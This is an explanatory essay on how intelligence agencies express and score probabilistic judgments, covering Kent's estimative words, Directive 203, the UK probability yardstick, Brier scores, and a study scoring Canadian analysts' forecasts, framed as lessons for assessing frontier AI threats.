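# Calibrated judgment in intelligence analysis and its lessons for government assessment of frontier AI threats

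## How intelligence agencies came to state likelihood, and how such judgments are scored

Intelligence analysts tell a government what is happening, or about to happen, in places it cannot observe directly. They piece together photographs, intercepted messages, agents' reports and newspapers, and much of what they write is judgment under uncertainty, such as that a rival state will probably test a missile this year or that a certain government is unlikely to fall. Such a judgment helps a minister or general only if they can tell how likely the analyst thinks the event is. It deserves trust only if the analyst has good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Intelligence agencies have struggled for about seventy-five years to make judgments that meet both conditions, and governments now want similar judgments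 about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. An NIE is the joint judgment of the whole US intelligence community, written for the most senior officials. The agencies concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility."

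Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had worked on the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled that a few days after the estimate came out, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the authors had had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the other Board members. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 to 80 to 20. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent began to wonder whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

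Kent and a sympathetic colleague on the Board, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They first reserved "possible" for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible and for which the evidence supported no odds at all, so they forbade modifiers, as in "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". For everything else they drew up a table. Their first attempt assigned numbers to eleven phrases, which made much finer distinctions than the evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and ended with five steps, running from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about six points) through "probable" (75%, give or take twelve) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take five). Kent also drafted a warning to readers that "unlikely" meant odds of about three to one against, and therefore about one chance in four that the thing would happen.

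The table never became official. Some colleagues pasted it on their walls, a good many laughed, and a few objected on principle. Kent called the objectors "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and that artificial definitions make language seem more precise than it is. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. The vocabulary was also impossible to enforce, because nobody at the drafting table was going to tell the Director of Central Intelligence that the phrase he had just written was not on the list. Foster left early, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading people one at a time.

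*How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) recounts that when a colleague complained that phrases like "50-50 odds" would make the CIA sound like a betting shop, Kent answered, "I'd rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet." The paper also gives a case in which vague wording did harm. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba's chance of success at 30%. The report for President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took as a favourable rating.

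Towards the end of the essay, Kent suggests that analysts write like this because, faced with a difficult estimate, they look for expressions that sound definite but absolve them of responsibility. Their prose then fills up with "apparently", "seemingly" and "reportedly". No outcome can contradict a phrase that commits the writer to nothing, so such judgments can't be checked later. The essay is about whether readers receive the judgment the writer intended, and Kent never proposes going back through the old estimates to count how many of the "probable" things had happened.

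### The Iraq estimate and what followed

Analysts adopted Kent's words without his numbers, and by 2002 they were mixing those words with flat assertions and levels of confidence. That September, as Washington debated war, several members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for an estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The committee's later account, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, records that the agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to the subject before they delivered this one in October.

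In *Key Judgments* (2003), the New York congressman Peter King put the declassified passages into the Congressional Record. The most consequential claim, "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", has no qualifier. Other claims are qualified, such as that Iraq would "probably" have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked, and that chances were "even" that smallpox was part of its biological programme. A box at the end sorts selected judgments into high, moderate and low confidence without defining the levels.

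The box is muddled. It lists Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under high confidence. Under moderate confidence, it lists the judgment that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was "likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009". That entry combines a statement about the present with a likelihood about the future, and the confidence level might apply to either. The items under low confidence are hardly judgments; one is "When Saddam would use weapons of mass-destruction." The use of "we judge" adds to the confusion. Kent had hoped that the phrase, if it caught on, would mean the same as "probably", but the 2002 estimate uses it for the claim that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes and then lists much the same claim under high confidence.

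Intelligence estimates had long included unqualified assertions. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, studied fifty words in the key judgments of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s and found that "will" was by far the most common, with over 700 occurrences.

One agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau, considered the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq had an integrated nuclear weapons programme, and its dissent appears in full in the *Key Judgments* (2002). The bureau thought the aluminium tubes that other agencies had linked to uranium enrichment were far more likely meant for artillery rockets, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. Kent had wanted analysts to be free to do much the same when the evidence supports no odds. After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical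 or biological weapons.

The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 were among the failures that led Congress to reorganise American intelligence. It did so through the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which took effect that December. Section 1017 required the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "red-team" analysis, in which somebody argues against the prevailing conclusion. Section 1019 required the Director to put someone in charge of regular, detailed reviews of finished intelligence. The reviewers were to check, among other things, whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". Congress did not require them to check whether the judgments had proved right. An earlier version of the section in the U.S. Code, *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*,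 also required the Director to report the findings to Congress by 1 December each year. The text as amended to December 2025 no longer includes that duty but does include a yearly survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity.

### Directive 203

The Director's office, ODNI, turned the law into rules with Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in June 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced that version on 2 January 2015, contains the scale that still applies. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two parallel sets of terms, each tied to the same seven percentage ranges. For example, "likely" and "probable" both mean 55–80%, and "very unlikely" and "highly improbable" both mean 5–20%. An analyst who mixes the two sets in one product must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

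ODNI also separates likelihood from analytic confidence, which describes how good the evidence behind a judgment is. Confidence may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about five hundred heads can put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% with high confidence. Someone given a coin that may be weighted, with no idea which way, would also say 50%, but with low confidence, and examining the coin could change that estimate a lot. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so "We have moderate confidence that Iraq is likely to have a weapon" breaks the rule. An analyst should write that Iraq is likely to have a weapon, and then state separately how confident the agency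 is in the basis for that judgment and why.

The eighth of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, on accuracy, says that analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, and that clear wording "permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available." This comes closer to scoring than anything in Kent's essay or the 2004 law. ODNI requires every agency to run a programme that evaluates its products against the standards, but the directive does not tell agencies to log forecasts, record outcomes and compare the two.

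It is hard to tell from outside how many analysts follow the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst reports writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which "a tiny percentage" used the framework. The writer also complains that the framework makes analysts think in steps of five percentage points, and proposes four broad bands instead. The recollection deserves some weight, though it is one person's impression, not a count. The complaint about false precision is weaker, because only the two bands at the ends are that narrow, and "likely" and "unlikely" each span 25 points.

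### The British yardstick

Britain has its own scale, the probability yardstick, which belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for analytic standards across government. According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, all all-source analysts in the government's intelligence analysis profession use it. Defence Intelligence also uses it in public updates on the war in Ukraine, and in *communicating probability* it explained to readers why the updates kept using the terms "unlikely" and "realistic possibility".

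The UK government's current official text is *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). It favours words over bare figures because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look more exact than it is. Like ODNI, it keeps analytic confidence separate from likelihood. It rates confidence high, moderate or low according to the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The table compares the yardstick with the American scale and Kent's.

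| Kent, 1964 | ODNI, Directive 203 | UK government, yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5 | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| (no term) | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Probably not: 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 50%, give or take 10 | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
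| Probable: 75%, give or take 12 | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| (no term) | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 93%, give or take 6 | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |

The American and British scales look alike but do not agree. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and those phrases may well leave a minister with very different impressions. Experiments on how readers interpret such words support this worry. "Realistic possibility" is also the kind of modified "possible" that Kent and Foster tried to ban, although here it has a number attached. The British scale leaves gaps between its bands, so an analyst who believes the chance is 22% must round up or down, while the American scale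 has no such gaps. Neither scale distinguishes a 4% chance from a 1% chance, which matters a good deal when the event is a catastrophe.

### How to score a judgment

Once a word stands for a range of percentages, anyone with a record of outcomes can test the judgments. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts. For N forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes o:

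Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Somebody who says 50% every time gets 0.25 on every question. (Some researchers use Brier's original form, which also adds the squared gap on the "no" side and so doubles all these figures.)

No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, so under this scoring rule the Board member who had 20% in mind would have scored 0.04, Kent with 65% about 0.42, and the member with 80% in mind 0.64, though all had approved the same sentence. But a single question cannot show who was the better judge. Kent's odds left a 35% chance of no attack, and outcomes with a 35% chance are common. Similarly, the Iraq estimate was badly wrong, but it cannot by itself show how often American estimates are wrong.

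Suppose an analyst gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance. If about eighty happen, the analyst is well calibrated, and the average score is about 0.16. If only sixty happen, the analyst is overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0% or 100% for the accuracy achieved. If ninety-five happen, the analyst is underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. Because the score squares each error, forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they believe. When the real chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, compared with about 0.18 for one who exaggerates to 95% and 0.20 for one who hedges at 60%.

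Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. If ten out of a hundred countries suffer a coup each year, the base rate is 10%, meaning how often such events happen before anyone considers the evidence on a particular case. A forecaster who knows nothing else can write "10%" beside every country each year and be perfectly calibrated. That forecast is nearly useless to a government that wants to know which embassies to worry about, because it has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

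Now bring in an analyst who knows the countries. This analyst gives 40% to twenty shaky ones, eight of which have coups, and 2.5% to the other eighty, two of which do. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated as well. The Brier score separates the two forecasters, because the one who recites the base rate scores 0.09 and the analyst scores 0.0675. The difference, 0.0225, is the value of the discrimination. More generally, a Brier score splits into parts:

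Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

where b is the base rate. The last term measures how hard the questions were, and no forecaster can change it. It is largest when half the events happen and shrinks towards zero as they become rare. So a tiny Brier score on a list of rare events may show only that the events were rare, and it makes little sense to compare scores earned on different sets of questions.

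Even so, starting from the base rate gives a forecaster some protection against a bad score. Jackisch (2026), writing from the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, argues in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* that analysts often give base rates too little weight. Jackisch proposes that analysts start from the base rate, treat their view of the particular case as a proposed adjustment, and use their analytic confidence to decide how large an adjustment to allow. This method combines likelihood and confidence, which ODNI tells analysts to state in separate sentences, into one final probability.

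Intelligence judgments expressed in words are harder to score than percentages. Under Directive 203, a "likely" event that comes true could score anywhere from 0.04, if the analyst meant 80%, to about 0.20, if the analyst meant 55%, so the scorer has to assume a number, usually near the middle of the band. A confidence level has no Brier score, since "high confidence" is not a probability. Scoring also needs a resolvable question, one worded so that by a set date anyone can tell whether the answer is yes or no. The claim, stated flatly, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was resolvable, and as a near-certainty it scores close to 1, the worst possible score. The forecast of an Iraqi nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009 was not resolvable, because it assumed that nobody would intervene, and the invasion removed the Iraqi government four years before 2007.

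Scorers can deal with most of these obstacles through careful wording and a few stated assumptions, and the arithmetic was already in print when Kent asked the Board's members for odds. Senior customers wanted odds too. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, described policymaking as a matter of "complicated bets about the future" and said it would help to have the betting odds. Yet Ciocca and colleagues found in 2021 that analysts still seldom put numbers on their forecasts. They argue that keeping score makes forecasters better, and they report that nearly all of the dozen or so forecasting programmes that two government research agencies launched between 2008 and 2018 had ended. The agencies worked on the wording of likelihood for decades before anyone scored the judgments in any number. By 2015 a reader could look up what an American analyst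 meant by "likely" but not how often events judged "likely" had happened.

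## Experiments on probability words and numbers

An official scale helps only if the people who write and read intelligence reports use its words as the scale defines them. Psychologists test this with a picture of a two-coloured circle and a pointer that spins and stops at random. The experimenter asks an analyst to say in words how likely the pointer is to land on one colour. Everyone can see the exact odds, so if two analysts choose different words, the difference comes from their vocabulary and not their evidence.

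### How analysts and readers understand the words

*Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes a study that Thomas Wallsten and two colleagues ran with 119 CIA analysts. Each analyst listed the phrases they normally used, ranked them from least to most likely, and then applied them to 101 circles whose coloured share ranged from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. Analysts listed eight phrases on average and 170 different phrases between them. Only about 70 of the 119 listed "likely" or "unlikely". Analysts kept fairly closely to their own rankings, so most of the variation was between analysts.

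Dhami ran a shorter version with 26 analysts from one British intelligence organisation, who averaged nearly ten years' experience. They used 145 different phrases to describe eleven circles. They used "possible" for chances from 10% to 60%, "unlikely" for 10% to 40%, and "likely" for 60% to 80%. They were most consistent at 0%, 50% and 100%, where they used phrases such as "impossible", "50/50" and "certain" with a single meaning each. Nobody used "realistic possibility", although Defence Intelligence's scale at the time used that phrase for 25% to 50%. The sample is small, but the task was easier than writing a real report, where analysts also have to work out the odds, so their wording is unlikely to be more uniform there.

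The number people attach to a probability phrase can also depend on the event it describes. Dhami cites an experiment by David Mandel, a Canadian behavioural scientist, in which analysts and students attached higher numbers to the same phrase when it described a military operation failing than when it described one succeeding.

An official table of likelihood words only partly removes these differences. David Budescu and colleagues tested the table used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with sentences from its reports. When readers had a link to the table, their interpretations matched the official meaning 27% of the time, and they opened the link about once in eight opportunities. When the numbers appeared in brackets after each phrase, the match rose to 40%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) recounts these results and repeats the experiment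 with the American scale from Directive 203. Its 924 participants, members of the public and over half of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. They gave the lowest, highest and best figure they thought the writers had in mind.

Average agreement with the official ranges was 32% among readers who saw no table and 66% among those who saw the range in brackets beside each phrase. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the phrase, helped much less. Of the four phrases tested, readers had the most trouble with "unlikely" and the least with "very likely".

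Readers' agreement with the official range was only two-thirds even when "5–20%" was printed in front of them, partly because of how agreement was measured. The measure divides the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the whole span of the two, so a reader who takes "very unlikely (5–20%)" to mean 10–15% scores only 33% despite being entirely inside the official band. The gap between the two groups is more informative than either figure, and it suggests that agencies should print the number in the sentence rather than in a table elsewhere.

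Agencies could also change the table to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. According to Dhami, one of the team, 61 Canadian and British analysts rated how well each figure from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace each official phrase. They put the phrases in roughly the official order but gave them values that differed from the official ones. Their figures for "very likely" and "almost certain" were indistinguishable, though Directive 203 gives those phrases separate bands. The researchers then set new bands based on how people understood the words. One method placed the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the number people associated equally with both. Readers understood the new lists better than the official American, British and IPCC ones.

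### What rounding to a few words loses

Even a reader who knows the scale by heart loses information, because "likely" could mean 56% or 79%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss on 888,328 forecasts. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, the volunteers gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

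The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier score. Under Directive 203, for example, a forecast of 62% counts as "likely" and becomes 67.5%. They repeated this with seven equal bands, which an older American guide implied, and then with three and with two. The three bands represent low, moderate and high confidence, which readers often take as likelihoods. The 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election encouraged that reading. Its key judgments used none of the official likelihood terms, and they reported that the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" and the National Security Agency "moderate confidence" that Putin had wanted to help Trump. The two bands represent verbs such as "we assess", from which a reader learns only that the analyst thinks a claim is more likely true than false.

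The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on average. Superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters, whom the project selected at the end of each year.

| Forecasters | Score before rounding | Directive 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
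| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

Rounding forecasts to coarse bands reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters most. In an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, objected that coarse scales discard the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". The largest percentage losses can mislead, though, because superforecasters often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% and were right. Their scores were close to zero, so even a small increase was a large percentage. For example, a 2% forecast for an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. With two bands, the forecast is rounded to 25%, the middle of the lower band, and scores 0.0625, about 156 times as high. The median loss for superforecasters, which such cases distort less,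 was 142% with two bands and 1.7% with the Directive 203 bands.

The official American scale loses very little accuracy when writer and reader both follow it. For forecasters as a whole the loss is under 1%, mainly because the scale has narrow bands at the two ends, where good forecasters' estimates were most informative. The case against verbs like "we assess", and against using confidence levels to express likelihood, is much stronger. But the rounding exercise assumes that readers turn every phrase back into the midpoint of its official band, which Wintle's readers did not do, so misunderstanding of the words probably loses more accuracy than the rounding.

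These results also bear on the proposal in The Cipher Brief to cut the scale to four bands. Friedman and colleagues calculated the smallest number of bands each person could use without a detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3. The study's regression implies only about three for an ordinary forecaster without training or teammates, and about four for one with both. This gives the proposal some support for ordinary forecasters. However, the test can miss real losses when a person has answered few questions, and a scale that suits the average analyst discards the most information from the best analysts.

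The data contradict an objection that Kent's "poets" might raise, that only the mathematically minded can use finer distinctions. Once the researchers allowed for forecasting skill, they found that training, teamwork and the number of questions answered predicted who gained from precision, while numeracy, education, abstract reasoning and thinking style did not. However, the forecasters were volunteers, and they made their predictions on average 76 days before a question closed. The study therefore doesn't show whether fine distinctions still help on questions several years out, which many intelligence estimates address.

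### Whether numbers mislead decision-makers

The most common argument for using words instead of numbers is that numbers look more scientific than the judgment behind them. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate avoided numbers because they would imply more rigour than intended. In a 2015 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. Mark Lowenthal, in a widely used intelligence textbook, asked how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, other than in greater conviction.

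Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the argument that numbers create an illusion of rigour. If it is right, officials who read numbers should be readier to approve risky action, react more strongly to good and bad odds alike, or see less need to wait for more information. The researchers recruited 407 national security professionals at two American military colleges, mostly officers around the rank of colonel, and a larger group of ordinary Americans online. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, and some also read about a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. They received the odds in either words or percentages, assigned at random. They rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information.

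None of the predictions held. Among the 199 officials in the smaller sample, who judged only the hostage rescue, average support for acting fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers also made the online participants more cautious. In the main sample of 208 officials, numbers lowered support for acting across all three scenarios by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, but they did make these officials more willing to wait. The safest conclusion is that numbers did not make any group more reckless, though it is less certain that they make senior officials more careful.

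Officials who read numbers may have been more cautious because those who read words pictured a safer and more promising mission. In one version of the rescue, some participants read that harm to civilians was "unlikely" and others that the chance was 35%. A review of how people usually understand such words, which the researchers used elsewhere in the paper to score answers, puts "unlikely" at 16%. It also puts "likely" and "very likely" a few points above the percentages that replaced them. If this gap in meaning explains the caution, the words misled the officials who read them. Friedman and colleagues leave the cause open, and say that further research should establish whether people who see numbers weigh the risks more carefully or are simply reluctant to act on numerical judgments.

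### Whether numbers make analysts worse

Numbers did worse in the same paper's second experiment. Participants gave probabilities on 35 questions, most of them factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half used percentages and half chose from seven phrases. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers converted each answer to the average number that people had in mind for the matching phrase on that question. Among officials, those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. In the online group, the difference was 11%.

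Officials who gave percentages were on average 26 points from 50%, against 19 points for colleagues who chose phrases, and this excess certainty accounted for the whole difference in accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the phrases restrained overconfident people. Someone who is nearly sure and giving a number may start at 100% and come down to 95%, whereas someone with a list of phrases may pick "very likely", which under Directive 203 covers probabilities as low as 80%.

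The size of the penalty depends on the number assigned to each phrase. For officials, it shrinks to 8% under the Directive 203 ranges and 6% under the review of common usage. It also depends on who is answering: without the worst quarter of participants, the penalty for officials was 5%, and among those who did better than the median there was no reliable penalty. Still, overconfidence in numbers extends beyond a few weak students at one war college. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners were heavily overconfident across more than 60,000 judgments, though two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

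An agency that switches from words to percentages should therefore expect some analysts to get worse at first, but the percentages would also make it easier to see which ones.

### Quotation out of context and uneasy readers

Officials also fear that a number will circulate without the report it came from. None of these experiments tested that, but the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden illustrates the concern. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%. President Obama described it on television as "a 55-45 situation", while other accounts say he decided it was a coin flip. The figures changed in the retelling, but anyone comparing them can still see that the analysts disagreed, and by how much.

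Words also get separated from their context, and then do more damage than numbers. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the "fair chance" report on the Bay of Pigs, had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good". Even "30%" without context would have served Kennedy better. Friedman and colleagues report that Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

Most of the reluctance to use numerical probabilities seems to come from writers rather than readers. Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers, which the psychologists Erev and Cohen called a preference paradox in 1990. In the hostage experiment, people who received percentages felt slightly more confident about their decisions than those who received words, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. The experiment included no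 presidents or cabinet ministers, and a few senior readers may well dislike percentages, but the evidence gives no reason to assume that they do.

### Numbers in a Canadian assessment unit

Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the prime minister's department, from 1995 to 2011. He gave his analysts a fixed set of probability terms, each with a number attached, and they recorded the number with every forecast. Mandel, who worked with Barnes, described the practice in the magazine Policy Options in 2014. For example, analysts judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that two countries would decide on an offensive war in the coming six months, and "almost certain [9/10]" that distrust would stop a country and an armed group from forming a closer alliance.

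Readers never saw the numbers, because the division removed them from the final reports. Analysts used them as a reminder of what their words were supposed to mean, and as a record that could be checked later. Barnes chose the terms after reviewing research on how people understand them, according to Dhami, and banned "realistic possibility" because it combines two probabilities. In a later test by Mandel, students on average understood the division's terms much as the analysts had intended.

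The analysts were still reluctant, and Dhami reports three objections from Barnes's account. They found it hard to calculate a figure when they had only partial knowledge of an event, they thought a figure would mislead readers with false precision, and they worried that managers would use the numbers to judge their performance. The second objection is much weaker if readers never see the figures. The third was reasonable. By the time Mandel met him, Barnes was already tracking how the forecast events had turned out, which intelligence organisations hardly ever do.

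## Scoring the forecasts in real intelligence reports

Barnes's records made it possible to score working intelligence reports. Reports are harder to score than answers in an experiment because analysts write them to inform officials, not to be scored. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored the reports that fifteen analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division wrote between March 2005 and December 2011.

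### From a report to a score

Someone first has to decide which sentences are forecasts. A page of an intelligence report usually contains several judgments, many about the past or present. The division's analysts sorted their own judgments, and their manager had the final say. They set aside explanations, such as the probable cause of a recent event, and conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely to follow". The researchers counted a judgment once even if it appeared both at the top of a report and later in the text.

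The analysts then gave each remaining forecast one of nine probabilities: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 or 100%. The exceptions were forecasts worded with "could" or "might", which they thought too vague to translate into numbers.

Two subject experts from outside the division then determined what had happened. They coded separate sets of forecasts, except for fifty that both coded, and agreed on 90% of those. They often could not give a clear yes or no, usually because the forecast was imprecise and the evidence was mixed. The researchers also dropped thirty forecasts written by teams and eighteen with incomplete records. Computing the Brier score is then simple arithmetic.

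| Stage | Judgments left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 | |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | 1,566 explanations and conditional forecasts |
| Forecasts with a recorded probability | 1,943 | 372 with vague wording |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | 381 with ambiguous outcomes |
| Scored forecasts | 1,514 | 48 by teams or with missing data |

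The scored forecasts make up about two-thirds of the unconditional forecasts and 39% of all the judgments. Leaving out the conditional forecasts matters because officials often want to know what will happen if they take a particular action. Leaving out the vague and ambiguous ones could make the analysts look more accurate than they were, since analysts may well write "could" when they find a question hard. Mandel and Barnes tested this by adding back some of the excluded forecasts. The average Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.097 when they treated every forecast without a number as a 50% forecast, and to 0.090 when they gave partial credit for ambiguous outcomes. Both scores are still far better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

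### What the Canadian forecasts showed

The score of 0.074 is the calibration error (0.016) minus discrimination (0.182) plus the difficulty of the questions (0.240). Forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.240, and the analysts' discrimination removed about three-quarters of that error. Mandel reported in Policy Options that, excluding the few forecasts of exactly 50%, 94% were on the correct side of 50%.

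Mandel and Barnes also measured discrimination as the chance that analysts had given a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, counting ties as half. The analysts scored 94%, compared with 50% for guessing. Senior analysts, mostly those with more than four years in the organisation, scored 95% and junior analysts 91%. Scores were 97% on forecasts that the coders rated easier and 91% on harder ones. Neither the importance of the question nor the length of the forecast made a detectable difference.

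The gap between senior and junior analysts is modest, and experience may not be its only cause. Seven senior analysts wrote 68% of the forecasts, and questions weren't assigned to analysts at random. A manager also reviewed every forecast, and other officials often commented on drafts, so the scores reflect the division's whole way of working as well as individual skill.

Calibration was good, with a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Few forecasts fell in the middle of the scale, and the analysts usually picked the right side, but the probabilities they gave were too far from 0 or 100 percent.

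The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions (a median of 10.6 points) than on easier ones (4.4 points). Laboratory studies usually find the reverse, with people overconfident on hard questions. The analysts were also more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they must defend their judgments to sceptical managers and officials, and because they know how serious an error on an important question can be. This explanation fits the pattern but remains a guess, because the study did not vary the pressure on analysts.

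Mandel and Barnes regard underconfidence as a lesser fault than overconfidence, and for most intelligence work they are probably right. But on the questions that ministers cared about most, the analysts expressed less certainty than their knowledge justified.

### Correcting underconfidence

An agency that knows its analysts are underconfident can adjust their figures afterwards. Mandel and Barnes used a formula that pushes every probability away from 50%:

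t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the analyst's probability, t is the corrected one, and a sets the strength of the push. When a is 1, the forecast stays the same. The researchers tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration. The formula raises the odds to the power a. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power 2.2 is about 11.2, so the corrected odds are about 11.2 to 1, or 92%.

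Since the analysts' scale has no 92%, the researchers then moved each result to the nearest of the nine values in use.

| Analyst's figure | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula gives | 0% | 1% | 8% | 29% | 50% | 71% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Nearest value on the scale | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The formula cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 points to 4.2, and the rounded version cut it to 4.6. The effect on the Brier score is smaller. Reducing the calibration error from 0.016 to 0.0018 lowers the score from 0.074 to about 0.060. Most of the remaining score comes from imperfect discrimination, which the formula cannot improve because it never changes the order in which an analyst ranks events.

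The rounded version would also be dangerous for warnings, because it turns "almost certain" into certain and "very unlikely", which meant 10% in this division, into 0%. The change hardly affects an average over 1,514 forecasts, but it could seriously mislead a minister reading about a possible invasion. An agency could avoid the problem by adding values such as 1% and 99% to its scale.

Mandel and Barnes chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts they then used to measure the improvement, so the correction would probably improve new forecasts less. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it. If an agency's analysts were overconfident, the formula would make their forecasts worse. Readers may also have already learned to adjust for a source's caution, in which case they would correct the figures a second time unless told about the change.

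### Whether the questions were easy

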